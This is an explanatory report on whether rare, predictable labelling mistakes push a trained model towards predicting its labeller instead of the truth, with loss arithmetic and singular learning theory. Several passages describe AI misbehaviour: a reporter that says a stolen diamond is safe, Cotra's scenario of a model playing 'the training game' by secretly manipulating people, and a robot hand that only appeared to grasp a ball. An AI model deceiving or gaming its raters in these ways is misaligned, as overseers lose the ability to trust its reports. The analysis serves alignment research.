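# Do rare labelling mistakes push a model to learn its labeller? Training pressure against complexity costs

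## Two things a model can learn from labels that are nearly always right

Supervised learning trains a model on examples to which a person, the labeller, has attached an answer, the label. Labellers sort photographs, mark reviews as positive or negative, and write answers to questions used to train language models, and they occasionally make mistakes.

A model trained on labels that are nearly always right can learn either to answer the question or to predict what the labeller would write. Both give the same answer wherever the labeller is right, so only the wrong labels distinguish them, and in a carefully labelled dataset these may be one in a hundred.

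### Labels, loss and the gradient

Training usually measures how far the model's output is from the label with cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the label. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a small classifier assigns a film review a 0.70 probability of being positive. The loss is −ln 0.70, or 0.36, if the label is "positive", and −ln 0.30, or 1.2, if it is "negative". The loss is zero when the model puts all its probability on the label, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

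Training lowers the average loss by changing the model's parameters, the stored numbers that fix its behaviour, in many small steps. The gradient gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter grows, and gradient descent moves each parameter a little the other way. In the textbook's classifier the gradient for one weight is

(probability − label) × input,

with the label written as 1 or 0. Take a review with three favourable words and two unfavourable ones, and a classifier whose weights are all zero, so that it gives "positive" a probability of 0.5. The label is 1. The gradients for the two word counts are −1.5 and −1.0, and with a step size of 0.1 the weights move to 0.15 and 0.10. Had the labeller marked the same review as negative by mistake, the same formula would have moved them to −0.15 and −0.10. The truth about the review appears nowhere in the formula; only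 the label does. Large networks learn by the same procedure with vastly more parameters, though there, as Jurafsky and Martin note, gradient descent carries no guarantee of reaching the lowest possible loss.

### Simplicity, counted in bits

Many models can fit the same labels, so the loss alone does not determine which one training produces. The common explanation for the outcome is that learners are biased towards simple solutions. Researchers often measure simplicity by description length, the number of bits needed to write a model down in a fixed language. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) points out that at most 2^k predictors can have a description of k bits or fewer, so short descriptions are scarce. The minimum description length rule, which dates back to Jorma Rissanen's 1978 work, selects the shortest predictor that agrees with all the data.

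In that bare form the rule has no room for wrong labels, since a model that answers correctly disagrees with every one of them. A two-part version allows disagreement and charges for it. This works because loss is itself a number of bits. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, set out the link, which comes from Claude Shannon's theory of codes: the loss on an example is the length of the message needed to transmit its label to someone who already has the model's predictions. Dividing by ln 2 turns the natural-logarithm figures into bits, so the film review costs about half a bit under the label "positive" and 1.7 bits under "negative". Bits of loss and bits of description are then in one currency. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, write the total cost of a model p as

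L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(label | input),

where L(p) is the length of the model's description and the sum runs over the training examples. The learner pays the first term once. The second grows with every example. On a small dataset a short model can therefore win although it predicts worse, and on a larger one the better predictor can earn back its extra length.

Marty and colleagues tested whether neural networks behave this way. Their networks had to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or larger than 5. Each image contained three clues: the shape of the digit, a colour that correlated with the answer in part of the data, and a small watermark from a bank of random patterns. Colour is simple to describe. The watermarks predict the answer well, but a network must memorise the patterns one by one to use them. The networks' reliance on each clue changed with the amount of data as the two-part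 cost predicts.

This supports treating trained networks as if they were penalised for complexity in bits, but does not prove it. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a survey of attempts to explain why large networks generalise, finds that the newer accounts all appeal to a preference for simple models, but none includes a proof connecting this kind of simplicity to generalisation. There is also no single measure of complexity, because description length leaves out whatever the learner already contains. A network first trained on a large amount of human writing already has part of a model of people before it sees any labels.

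### The hidden chair

Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a case where the two things a model can learn give different answers. A labeller quickly counts the chairs in a video of a room but misses one that is behind something else. People who review the video more carefully also miss it, so they conclude that the first count was right.

Suppose the room holds five chairs and the label is "four". The model has detected the fifth chair, perhaps from a leg visible for a few frames, and has enough information about people to predict that the labeller would overlook it. The intended model answers from its information about the world, even where the labeller would be wrong, so it answers "five". The labeller model predicts what the labeller would say, mistakes included, so it answers "four".

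If each model gives a probability of 0.9 to its own answer and 0.1 to the other's, the intended model has a loss of 3.3 bits on this example and the labeller model has a loss of 0.15 bits. The wrong count has a lower loss than the right one, so the gradient pushes the parameters towards the wrong count. When every chair is in plain view, the two models give the same answer with the same loss.

Both suppositions are needed, because a mistake separates the intended model from the labeller model only when the model being trained knows the right answer and can predict the error. If it has also missed the fifth chair, both models answer "four" and fit the label equally well. If it has found the chair but has no sign that the labeller would miss it, the labeller model predicts "five", because a competent person would write that, and both models receive the full penalty for the wrong label.

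### Slips, error rules and whole labellers

A labeller who counts five chairs and hits the wrong key has made a random slip, which a learner cannot predict from the video. The learner's best general response to such slips is to be slightly less confident everywhere. If one label in a hundred is a slip, a probability of 0.99 on the right answer gives the lowest average loss. The intended model and the labeller model can make this adjustment equally well. A large network may also memorise individual slips, but that lowers the loss only on those examples.

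Donoway and colleagues measure how much predictive structure a model has taken from its training data. They take the number of bits needed to encode the training labels while the model is still learning, and subtract the number the finished model would need to encode the same number of new labels. The difference is close to zero for random labels.

A predictable mistake is a wrong label that a learner could foresee from the input and from facts about the labeller. The missed chair is one example, and a labeller who trusts any official-looking document, or who always confuses two similar birds, makes many more. These mistakes have structure, and a model that captures it will predict new labels better. Predictability comes in degrees. A learner may be able to tell that the labeller often fails on a certain kind of question, but not which of those questions the labeller will get wrong.

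A network can capture a predictable mistake without modelling the whole labeller. It may need only an error rule, a short rule that reproduces one kind of mistake. In the chair example, the rule could be "leave out any chair that is more than half covered". The network could apply this rule to its counts and otherwise answer from its knowledge of the world. A labeller model represents what the labeller looks at, what the labeller believes, and how the labeller reasons from one to the other. It yields a prediction for any question, including kinds of question on which no one has yet made a mistake. So a wrong label is evidence of pressure away from the intended model, but it does not by itself show whether that pressure leads to an error rule or a labeller model.

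### Beyond what the labeller can check

An error rule for chairs is only a nuisance, but alignment researchers worry about the full labeller model because they would like to ask AI systems about things people cannot verify. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary vault, where an AI system operates the machinery to protect a diamond. One part of the system predicts what the security camera will show after a given series of actions. Another part, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People train the reporter on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answer.

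Now the system considers a plan too intricate for anyone to follow. At the end of it the diamond is gone, but the camera has been tampered with and still shows it in place. The prediction is accurate, so information about the tampering must be somewhere in the system's processing. The model "knows" of the theft in that sense, and the same sense applies to the fifth chair. One possible reporter translates this information into human terms and answers that the diamond is gone. Another works out what a person would conclude from the video and answers that the diamond is safe. Both had perfect scores in training. If the system chooses its plans by the second reporter's answers, a plan that fools the camera looks as good as a plan that protects the diamond.

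Christiano and colleagues call the first reporter the direct translator and the second the human simulator. The direct translator corresponds to the intended model, and the human simulator to the labeller model, which Christiano sometimes calls the instrumental model in other writing. If the labels contain no mistakes, the two have equal loss, and the learner's bias towards simple solutions determines which one emerges. Mistakes can favour only the human simulator, because it can copy any systematic error and so reach a lower loss than the direct translator.

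The table compares the possible models. The middle answer column is for a model that has learned the intended behaviour plus the error rule about half-covered chairs.

| Situation | Label | Intended model | Intended model with error rule | Labeller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five chairs, all in view | five | five | five | five |
| Five chairs in view, labeller hits the wrong key | six | five | five | five |
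| Five chairs, one mostly covered | four | five | four | four |
| Diamond gone, camera shows it in place | none | gone | gone | safe |

During training, the intended model's answers differ from those of the other two only in the third row, where the error rule and the labeller model give the same answers. Their differences would do harm in the last row, which is outside the training data.

### One wrong label in a hundred

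As an invented example, suppose a model learns to answer 100,000 questions from human labels. Of these questions, 5% are hard examples, meaning the small part of the data where the labeller's mistakes are concentrated. The labeller gets 20% of the hard questions wrong and all the others right. That gives 95,000 easy questions with correct labels, 4,000 hard ones with correct labels and 1,000 hard ones with wrong labels. The mistake rate, the fraction of all labels that are wrong, is 1%. The answer to this report's question also depends heavily on how many of the 1,000 mistakes a learner could predict, which is unknown.

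Training pressure is how strongly training favours one model over another. It has two measures: the loss that one model saves compared with the other, and the size of the gradient towards it. When mistakes are this rare, the saving must be small on average. Donoway and colleagues show in a simplified model that structure which appears only on rare inputs adds proportionally little to expected performance on new examples, and a labeller's blind spots are structure of that kind. But the saving adds up over the dataset, and Christiano has argued that in a large enough dataset it must outweigh the complexity cost.

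Two complexity costs can oppose the training pressure to learn the labeller. The description cost is the extra bits needed to specify one model rather than the other, under the learner's bias towards simple solutions. The computation cost is the extra processing one model needs for each answer. These costs can favour different models, since a model with a short description may take a long time to run. The labeller model may not be the more complex of the two, and if it is simpler, the learner would favour it even without labelling mistakes. If it does take more bits to describe, the break-even point is the amount of data at which the loss saved by predicting mistakes equals the extra description cost.

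Does that 1% of wrong labels pay for whatever extra a labeller model costs?

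## The argument that enough data makes any predictable mistake count

In a 2021 proposal for training models to answer questions honestly, Paul Christiano argued that rare labelling mistakes do push a model to learn its labeller once the dataset is large enough. The labeller model fits the training data by construction, while the intended model disagrees with the data wherever people made a mistake. If people keep collecting data indefinitely, sometimes make mistakes, and do nothing clever to fix or ignore them, training will converge on the labeller model "no matter how good our inductive bias is". Inductive bias is a learner's preference for some models over others before it sees the data, which here means a preference for simple solutions.

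Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some of the labels are wrong.
2. The model can predict which ones.
3. The labeller model therefore fits the labels better than the intended model does.
4. This advantage grows with the amount of data, while the bias towards simplicity stays the same size.
5. With enough data, the labeller model wins.

The two-part cost, description plus loss, puts this into symbols. Suppose the labeller model takes d more bits to describe than the intended model, and saves s bits of loss on the average example. After n examples, it has the lower total cost if

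s × n > d.

Some n satisfies this for any s above zero, as long as s and d stay fixed as the data grows. Christiano thought it quite possible that d is negative, and gave this as a separate reason to worry.

He worried less about mistakes in the data than about a model failing to learn to answer honestly even from perfect labels. He was relatively optimistic that machine learning offers many ways to keep a small number of errors from causing trouble. His conclusion about large datasets applies only if nobody uses those methods.

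### Whether a label can be wrong

Hardly anyone in this debate expects perfect labels. Christiano wrote that perfect agreement between the labels and the intended model seems impossible. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who defends a version of the argument, thinks people might be able to label diamonds without error, though even this would be difficult in a large and varied dataset. He thinks mistakes are certain when the labels concern human values.

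One reader of Christiano's proposal had a more basic doubt about whether the intended model and the labeller model differ at all. People set up the training process, the reader argued, so any "real" answer is ultimately a human answer. Christiano replied with an example in which someone enters a data centre, gets control of the drives holding the surveillance logs, and alters the logs to hide the entry. The model reports that no one entered, as would a person relying on the logs. Everyone can recognise that this answer is wrong, even though nobody has a precise general definition of an honest answer.

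The reader then gave a milder case. If the question is about a security breach, "no one entered" can be a fair answer even though an authorised employee walked in. Another reader mentioned questions such as whether a painting is good, where the answer depends on the person judging. For questions like these, the intended model has to model people too, and it may be unclear whether a given label is a mistake. The argument is stronger for missed chairs and stolen diamonds, where the label conflicts with a fact that does not depend on the labeller.

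### Mistakes that the model can foresee

Christiano limits his concern to mistakes that the model can identify because other mistakes, as with the hidden chair, don't separate the two models. He therefore aims for labels with no mistakes the model can identify. This is easier than making every label correct, but it gets harder as models improve. Many mistakes that look random to a small network may be predictable to a larger one, so s depends on the learner as well as the labels.

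Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, claims that people's mistakes are mostly predictable. In item 20 of his 2022 "List of Lethalities", a list of reasons to expect such systems to kill everyone, he writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". If so, the explanation that best predicts human answers also predicts the errors. Yudkowsky presents this as a fact about the environment, which no choice of learner can change. He adds that a system which perfectly learned what human raters reward, and perfectly maximised it, would kill them. The item is dense, and *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue about it between Eli Tyre and Wentworth, begins with one of them saying that he does not understand it.

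Item 20 gives no error rate, and it doesn't need one, because its premise includes the word "perfectly" and a perfect learner captures an advantage of any size. The claim that errors are compactly describable helps the argument, because a network can easily learn an error that has a short description. But it also weakens the argument, because that short description is itself an error rule. A network that has learned the rule about half-covered chairs already gets the full benefit of predicting that kind of mistake, so a complete labeller model would gain nothing more from it.

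Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, doubts that networks would work out the labelling process, because he thinks it is very hard for a learner to infer the distant cause of its observations. People learn about their brain's reward circuitry by reading neuroscience, not by experiencing rewards. When they do infer a hidden cause, it is usually the wrong one, as in religions that attribute natural disasters to an angry being. Pope also points out that gradient descent readily memorises the exceptions to a simple rule, even when a more complex rule would explain them. The comparison with reward circuitry is less convincing for a network trained on human writing, since that writing includes the neuroscience and a great deal about how people check things and what they overlook.

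Wentworth partly accepted Pope's point. He replied that the full labelling process might be too complex for a network to learn early in training, but that the network would still pick up simple patterns in the errors. He mentioned a simulated robot hand that people trained by rating its attempts to grasp a ball. The hand learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball.

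This reply preserves the second step of the argument but changes the conclusion, because the trick with the camera is only an error rule. Reaching a labeller model also requires assuming that the mistakes are so varied that a single model of the person is simpler than a set of separate rules for each kind of mistake.

### What a better match earns

Wentworth made his case in a discussion of a training story that Alex Turner, also an alignment researcher, wrote in 2022. In the story, an AI system has already learned what a diamond is from large amounts of ordinary data. People then reward it for approaching diamonds, and Turner expects it to end up valuing diamonds. Wentworth called the story's assumption of perfect labels a fatal flaw. He argued that once the system has some internal representation of the labelling process, training will strengthen that representation more than the concept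 of a diamond, because the labelling process matches the label in cases where the diamond concept does not. The reverse almost never happens, and when it does, random noise is the cause.

This one-sidedness is why rare mistakes can matter, since nothing in the correct labels offsets them. But it is complete only if the labeller model is never wrong about the labeller. A real model will sometimes predict a mistake where the labeller answered correctly. If it gave the wrong answer a probability of 0.9, it loses as much on that example as it gains on a mistake it correctly predicted. It can avoid this by matching its probabilities to how often the labeller is wrong, for example by putting 0.2 on the wrong answer for a kind of question the labeller gets wrong one time in five. On average, a predictor that knows the true frequencies for each kind of question does at least as well as one that ignores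 them. So s stays above zero if the labeller's mistakes are at all predictable, but it may be much smaller than the number of mistakes suggests.

A similar argument applies when people rate a system's behaviour instead of supplying the answers. Ajeya Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, on a wide range of tasks with human feedback. To simplify, she assumes that the company races to build the most powerful model it can, that this kind of training is enough to produce one, and that the company takes only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover. In this scenario, Alex becomes a capable planner and understands how its own training works. It then has an incentive to play "the training game" by appearing safe at all times while secretly manipulating people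 in some cases.

Rater mistakes create that incentive. Cotra writes that because people's judgement has systematic errors, there are "many scenarios" in which deceit earns a higher reward. Being straightforwardly honest and obedient therefore does not maximise reward. Her summary of the argument gives no error rate, only the phrase "many scenarios". She doesn't need a rate if Alex already chooses its actions to maximise reward, because it will then take an opportunity that comes up once in a thousand tasks. But this assumes that training has already produced a model that aims at reward. The phrase "many scenarios" does not settle whether one mistake in a hundred is enough to produce such a model when honesty earns the same reward in the other ninety-nine cases.

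### Networks that learn from mostly bad labels

Experiments on label noise seem to contradict this argument. Zack Davis raises them in *and all the shoggoths merely players*, a fictional dialogue between a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia. Doomimir says that human raters will make mistakes, and that training will therefore favour modelling the process that assigns rewards. Simplicia finds this plausible "as philosophy", but she does not see how to reconcile it with a 2017 result from David Rolnick and colleagues, who reported that networks still learn to recognise handwritten digits well with twenty noisy labels for every correct one. She asks why, if networks are so robust, biased ratings would cause anything worse than a small drop in performance.

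As Simplicia herself mentions, the result holds only if the correct label remains slightly more common than the most common wrong one. If the twenty noisy labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, an image of a 3 has, on average, three "3" labels (the correct one and two of the noisy ones) and two for each of the other digits. A network that learns these frequencies is very unsure, but its top answer is still right, because it gives "3" a probability of about 14% and every other digit slightly under 10%.

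Wentworth used the same reasoning in reply. If people label images of 1 as "7" a fifth of the time, a network should learn to give "7" a probability of about 20%, and its top answer will still be "1". He noted that in the experiments with biased noise, the correct label was always at least as common as any other. Accuracy was nearly 90% when the correct label was slightly more common than any wrong one, and fell to about 50% when a wrong label became equally common. Another commenter objected that accuracy had started to fall well before that point, which this account does not predict, although a shortage of data may explain it. Wentworth thought the experiment had little relevance either way.

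Its relevance depends on how precisely the learner can locate the mistakes. In the invented dataset of 100,000 questions, the labeller is right on 80% of the hard ones. If a network can detect only that a question is hard, the right label is the more common one for every kind of question it can distinguish, so its top answer stays right, as with the digits. But nearly all the labels are wrong in the situations where the labeller fails, such as a chair behind a sofa. If the network can also recognise those situations, the results on noise give no reason to expect its top answer to stay right there, even though the mistake rate over the whole dataset is still 1%.

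Correct top answers also don't show whether a network is predicting its labeller. A network can give the right answer to every hard question by predicting a labeller who is right four times out of five. Random noise on digits cannot test for this, because the noise doesn't come from a labeller with beliefs to model.

### Whether the advantage grows

The fourth step makes two claims: that the labeller model's lead increases with the data, and that the bias towards simplicity does not.

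Turner thinks that rare errors do little. He wrote that perfect labels are not crucial to his story, and that there is "a rather smooth relationship" between the quality of the labelling and the strength of the value that training instils, apart from a few possible jumps when the labelling is very poor. He has in mind between 50 and 1,000 occasions for reward. If someone's hand slips and the system gets a reward at the wrong moment, this weakly reinforces something irrelevant, such as turning around near a wall. Turner accepts that the system may pick up several stray values this way, as long as its value for diamonds is strong.

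Turner asked what would go wrong if the trainer rewarded the system 99% of the time for cut gems but only 90% of the time for uncut ones, or was in a bad mood and rewarded it a little too rarely for the first five minutes. Wentworth answered that neither mistake is the dangerous type, because in both the trainer withholds a reward that the system should have received. The dangerous mistake, he argued, is to reward something the trainer does not want, such as approaching a convincing fake. This strengthens a concept like "things that look like diamonds" relative to "diamonds", and the first concept will then determine what the system does when the two conflict. Trainers can add fakes with correct labels, but only fakes that they can recognise. Turner was still not convinced. He expected the concept of looking like a diamond to remain weak, because many of the other rewards, for instance in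 games where the system collects diamonds, would hardly involve it. He said, though, that the exchange had left him a little more worried.

The two also disagree about how much a better match matters. Wentworth expects a concept's weight to grow exponentially with the number of bits it correctly predicts. Turner hypothesised that the effect is linear in the proportion of errors and exponential in what he calls ontology-distance, roughly how far a concept is from the ones the system already has.

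Suppose 1,000 labels include ten predictable mistakes, and each model gives probability 0.9 to its own answer and 0.1 to the other's. In the exponential version, each mistake multiplies the odds in favour of the labeller model by nine, so ten mistakes multiply them by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. In a linear version, a model could gain one unit of strength whenever it agrees with the label. The labeller model would then have 1,000 units and the intended model 990, a lead of about 1%. With twice as many labels and mistakes, the exponential factor rises to about twelve billion billion, while the linear lead is still about 1%.

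If Turner is right, the relative advantage does not grow with the data, and there may be no break-even point. Complexity still has an exponential effect in his version, so if one extra bit of description halves a model's strength, a 1% lead can never make up for it. In Wentworth's version, loss and complexity both have exponential effects, so bits of loss saved can offset bits of description.

Each version suits a different kind of learner. The inequality s × n > d describes a Bayesian learner, which gives each candidate model a probability and updates it with every label, so the odds multiply. Turner was discussing reinforcement learning, and he objected to the word "label" because his system never receives an exact gradient towards a fixed answer. A reward strengthens whatever processing led up to it. His linear rule is therefore less natural for a model trained directly on human answers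 with cross-entropy loss. But gradient descent does not assign probabilities to complete models, so the exponential rule does not automatically apply either.

Wentworth later said that the exponential form was not obvious, and that he did not think much depended on it. He listed several other conditions, any of which would be enough in his view. Training might be long and the data varied. Gradient descent might be so good at finding the lowest loss that it eliminates concepts that match the labels imperfectly. The concept that matches the labels might come more naturally to the network than the intended one. Or the competition between concepts could be winner-take-all, so that even a small, steady lead decides it. The argument therefore no longer follows from arithmetic alone. It depends on claims about how training works, and the exchange included no measurements of any of them.

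The other half of the fourth step, that the bias towards simplicity stays the same size, is also less secure than it looks. Christiano treated gradient descent as if it minimised the loss plus a penalty on how far the parameters move from their starting values. A reader asked how a network trained this way could be said to "spend bits" at all. Another answered that a penalty on squared distance is equivalent to a Gaussian prior, a bell-shaped probability distribution over the parameters, so that the penalty is the negative logarithm of a probability and can be counted in bits. The quantity to minimise is then

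total loss over n examples + c × (distance from the start)².

If c is fixed, the first term grows with the data and the second does not, as the argument requires. But engineers usually minimise the average loss plus a penalty whose coefficient they choose. Dividing the expression by n shows that this coefficient corresponds to c/n. If they keep the coefficient the same as the dataset grows, c grows in proportion to n, and more data never reduces the penalty's weight relative to the loss. The fourth step then holds only if they reduce the coefficient as they add data. An explicit penalty is only one source of a network's bias towards simplicity, and longer training can weaken the bias by letting the parameters move further. Still, whether the bias stays fixed depends partly on how people set up the training.

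### Winning in the end

Turner and Wentworth also disagree about what winning means. Turner and Pope expect training to produce a large collection of overlapping values. Turner compares these to parties at a bargaining table, where having more of them improves the chance that some match what people want. Wentworth replied that if all of them are imperfect copies of the intended value, many may fail in the same unusual situation. A group of similar concepts with enough combined weight could also control what the system does. Turner's hope is more plausible for a system that can divide its efforts between several aims than for one that answers questions. If part of a network has detected that the diamond is gone, but a slightly stronger part predicts that a person would call it safe, the network's most likely answer is "safe".

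Davis objects to the last step for a different reason. In a comment under the dialogue, he writes that a philosophical argument about what happens "in the limit" cannot settle how likely this outcome is, because that is a complicated empirical question about how networks generalise and how people built the particular system. Searching through all possible programs for the one with the highest reward is very different from training a network on human text, adjusting it with feedback and stopping early.

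Wentworth replied in the voice of Doomimir, warning that he would not necessarily say all of it himself. He used Christiano's 2015 example of a video showing only the words "I'll give you $100 if you classify this as an apple". A system that predicts human labels might well call it an apple. Wentworth argued that people can easily see why, so a learner does not need unlimited data or intelligence to find such patterns. This makes it plausible that a capable model could represent the labeller's weaknesses, but it does not establish that a few wrong labels would lead the model to base its answers on those weaknesses.

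Davis's dialogue also contains evidence that bears on the 1% more directly than the digits do. Simplicia describes a system that learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand edge of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the system still went to the right-hand edge. Placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to correct this. She offers this as a reason for optimism, since a small change to the training data produced the intended behaviour. But it also means that a couple of percent of the data can decide between two policies that behave the same way on the rest. The rare episodes favoured the intended policy here, whereas a labeller's predictable mistakes favour the unintended one. The game is also an easy case, because "go to the coin" is hardly more complex than "go right", so the rare episodes had almost no extra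 complexity to outweigh.

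## How many mistakes it takes to pay for a model of the labeller

In the coin game, the rare episodes had to outweigh almost no extra complexity, but a model of the labeller may add a good deal. Given the saving s, the inequality s × n > d gives the amount of data n needed to outweigh the added complexity d. The saving depends on how often the labeller is wrong and how many of those mistakes a learner can predict.

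### The break-even point

Suppose that a fraction e of the labels is wrong, that each question has two possible answers, and that a model cannot tell which labels are wrong. The best it can do is to be calibrated, meaning that it gives the right answer a probability of 1 − e every time. It then loses −log₂(1 − e) bits on a correct label and −log₂ e bits on a wrong one. The average is

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

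At a mistake rate of 1%, a correct label costs 0.0145 bits and a wrong one 6.64 bits, which averages to 0.081 bits per example. A model that foresaw every mistake would lose nothing, so it would save all of H(e). If K is the labeller model's extra description cost (the d of the inequality), the break-even point is

N = K / H(e).

The table uses K = 9,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte, as an illustrative assumption. The real value depends on what information the network already contains about people.

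| Mistake rate | Bits saved per example | Bits saved per mistake | Break-even in examples | Mistakes among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.469 | 4.7 | 19,200 | 1,920 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 8.1 | 111,000 | 1,110 |
| 0.1% | 0.0114 | 11.4 | 789,000 | 789 |
| 0.01% | 0.00147 | 14.7 | 6,110,000 | 611 |

The number of mistakes matters more than their fraction. From the top row to the bottom, the mistake rate falls by a factor of 1,000, but the number of mistakes needed falls only by a factor of three. Fewer are needed because each mistake a model fails to predict takes more bits to encode when mistakes are rarer. When the mistake rate e is small, predicting a mistake saves about log₂(1/e) + 1.44 bits.

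So a low mistake rate gives little protection in a large dataset. With a million labels, the benefit of predicting every mistake would outweigh the added complexity at a mistake rate of 1% or even 0.1%. To prevent this, people would have to get the rate down to about 0.076%, or 760 wrong labels in the million.

Questions with more than two answers lower the break-even point, because the calibrated model must spread its probability over the possible wrong answers. If ten wrong answers are equally likely, each wrong label takes another 3.3 bits to encode. At a mistake rate of 1%, the saving rises to 0.114 bits per example, and the break-even point falls from 111,000 examples to 79,000. This assumes that the labeller model predicts which wrong answer the labeller will give, as it would for a miscount caused by one hidden chair.

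### What a cheaper rival takes

The table compares the labeller model with a weak baseline, a model that is equally confident about every question. In the invented dataset of 100,000 questions, all the mistakes fall among the 5% that are hard, and the labeller gets 20% of those wrong. A model that can tell hard questions from easy ones can give the right answer a probability of 0.8 on the hard ones and 1 on the rest. Its average loss is H(0.2), or 0.72 bits, on the hard questions and zero on the easy ones, which comes to 0.05 × 0.72, or 0.036 bits per example, over the whole dataset.

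This model cuts the loss from 0.081 to 0.036 bits per example without predicting any particular mistake. It can still be the intended model, since its top answer is always correct. Recognising hard questions also makes the model's description longer, but even if it added 500 bits, the lower loss would offset them after about 11,000 examples.

Predicting mistakes can save only the remaining 0.036 bits per example, so a 9,000-bit labeller model breaks even at about 249,000 examples instead of 111,000. In the dataset of 100,000 questions, perfect prediction would save about 3,610 bits in total, so a labeller model larger than that would add more bits than it saves.

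Assuming that the labeller model predicts every mistake is also generous. Suppose it predicts half of the 1,000 mistakes and raises no false alarms. The other 500 are spread among 4,500 hard questions, where the model gives the wrong answer a probability of one in nine. It saves 0.0135 bits per example, so the break-even point is about 669,000 examples. Predicting half the mistakes achieves only 37% of the possible saving, because the model gives each remaining mistake a lower probability, so each takes 3.2 bits to encode instead of 2.3.

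False alarms reduce the saving even more. Suppose the model can only identify a group of 1,000 hard questions on which the labeller is wrong half the time. The group again contains half of all the mistakes, but within it the model can do no better than give both answers equal probability. The saving drops to 0.0044 bits per example, and the break-even point rises to about 2.1 million.

Random slips save nothing at any size of dataset, so only the predictable mistakes count towards the break-even point.

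Error rules can save the same bits as the labeller model. Suppose that each rule adds 300 bits of complexity and predicts one kind of mistake perfectly. Predicting a mistake on a hard question saves about 2.3 bits at first, so a single rule saves as many bits as it adds after roughly 130 mistakes of its kind. If the labeller makes ten kinds of mistake, ten rules predict all of them and add 3,000 bits, which they save together after about 83,000 examples. The labeller model cannot do better than the rules, because it needs 6,000 bits more and the rules already predict every mistake.

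If the labeller makes 100 kinds of mistake, the rules take 30,000 bits, and the labeller model achieves the same saving with fewer. With these invented figures, the labeller model is smaller than the rules once there are more than 30 kinds of mistake. More data with the same kinds of mistake therefore favours predicting the mistakes in some way, but only data with new kinds of mistake favours a labeller model over a set of error rules.

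### The Bayesian version of the trade-off

So far K has been a fixed number of bits in some unspecified language, but a network is a list of real-valued parameters. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, derives the penalty for complexity from those parameters. It describes a Bayesian learner that starts with a prior probability distribution over all parameter settings.

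The central quantity is the free energy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner's prior and model together assign to the whole dataset. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) shows that it splits into two parts: the expected training loss after learning, and a measure of how far learning has moved the distribution away from the prior. These correspond to the loss and the description length in the two-part cost. For large n, Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, gives an expansion whose two leading terms are

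free energy ≈ nL + c log n.

Here L is the average loss at the best parameter setting and c is the learning coefficient, a measure of effective complexity that most authors write as λ. The logarithms are natural, so the units are nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits).

The learning coefficient, c, measures how precisely the parameters must be set. For small ε, the settings whose loss is within ε of the best occupy a share of the prior roughly proportional to ε^c. If c is small, many settings do almost equally well, and the learner needs little information to find one of them. In a classical statistical model, where there is a single best setting and every parameter affects the loss, c is half the number of parameters. Each parameter then adds ½ log n to the complexity penalty, because n examples determine it to a precision of about 1/√n. Neural networks contain many parameters that can change together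 without changing the output, so their learning coefficients are lower than half their number of parameters.

The same formula applies to separate regions of one network's parameter space, and the learner concentrates on the region with the lowest free energy. Let one region contain settings that behave as the intended model, and another contain settings that behave as the labeller model. If the labeller model's loss is lower by g nats per example and its learning coefficient is higher by Δc, it gains gn and pays Δc log n. The two regions are level when

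n / log n = Δc / g.

Perfectly predicting the mistakes on the hard questions saves 0.036 bits, or 0.025 nats. With a complexity gap of 100, also an invented figure, the crossing is near n = 42,600. If the model predicts only half the mistakes, the crossing moves to about n = 126,000.

The penalty now grows with the amount of data, but so slowly that this changes little. At the first crossing, the gap of 100 carries a penalty of about 1,070 nats, or 1,540 bits. With ten times the data, the gain is ten times as large, while the penalty is only a fifth larger. A gap of 500 would put the crossing near 248,000 examples, about where a fixed penalty of 9,000 bits put it. Christiano's claim that the bias towards simplicity stays the same size as data accumulates is not quite right for a Bayesian learner, but his conclusion still holds, because the gain grows with n and the penalty only with log n.

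Without predictable mistakes, g is zero and only the complexity term is left. *Patterning* (2026) covers the general case of solutions with equal loss, using the learning coefficient to determine which one a Bayesian learner favours. More data increases the lead of whichever model has the lower coefficient, even if that is the labeller model and every label is correct.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to AI alignment. Its hypothetical example is a choice between a simple, misaligned solution and a complex, aligned one with slightly lower loss. The learner may prefer the misaligned solution while data is scarce, but more data leads it to the aligned one. When the labels contain predictable mistakes, however, the intended model has the higher loss, so more data pushes the learner away from it.

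### Transitions in small networks

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) directly tested the crossing formula on a tiny network that must compress six inputs into two hidden units and reconstruct them. The network's weights can be drawn as six arrows in a plane, and its good solutions form regular polygons. A pentagon represents five inputs and neglects the sixth, with a loss of 0.0687 and a learning coefficient of 7. A hexagon represents all six, with a loss of 0.0482 and a learning coefficient of 8.5.

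From these values and a constant that depends on the prior, Chen and colleagues calculated that a Bayesian learner should switch from pentagon to hexagon at 601 examples. When they sampled from the learner's distribution at different dataset sizes, the switch appeared between 600 and 700. This close match depends heavily on the constant, since the two main terms alone would put the switch near 445. *Programs as Singularities* (2025), which applies the theory to learning programs, also treats the smaller terms as likely to matter and the learning coefficient as a starting point for the theory. Nobody has calculated those terms for a labeller model, so a figure like 42,600 can be trusted to an order of magnitude at most.

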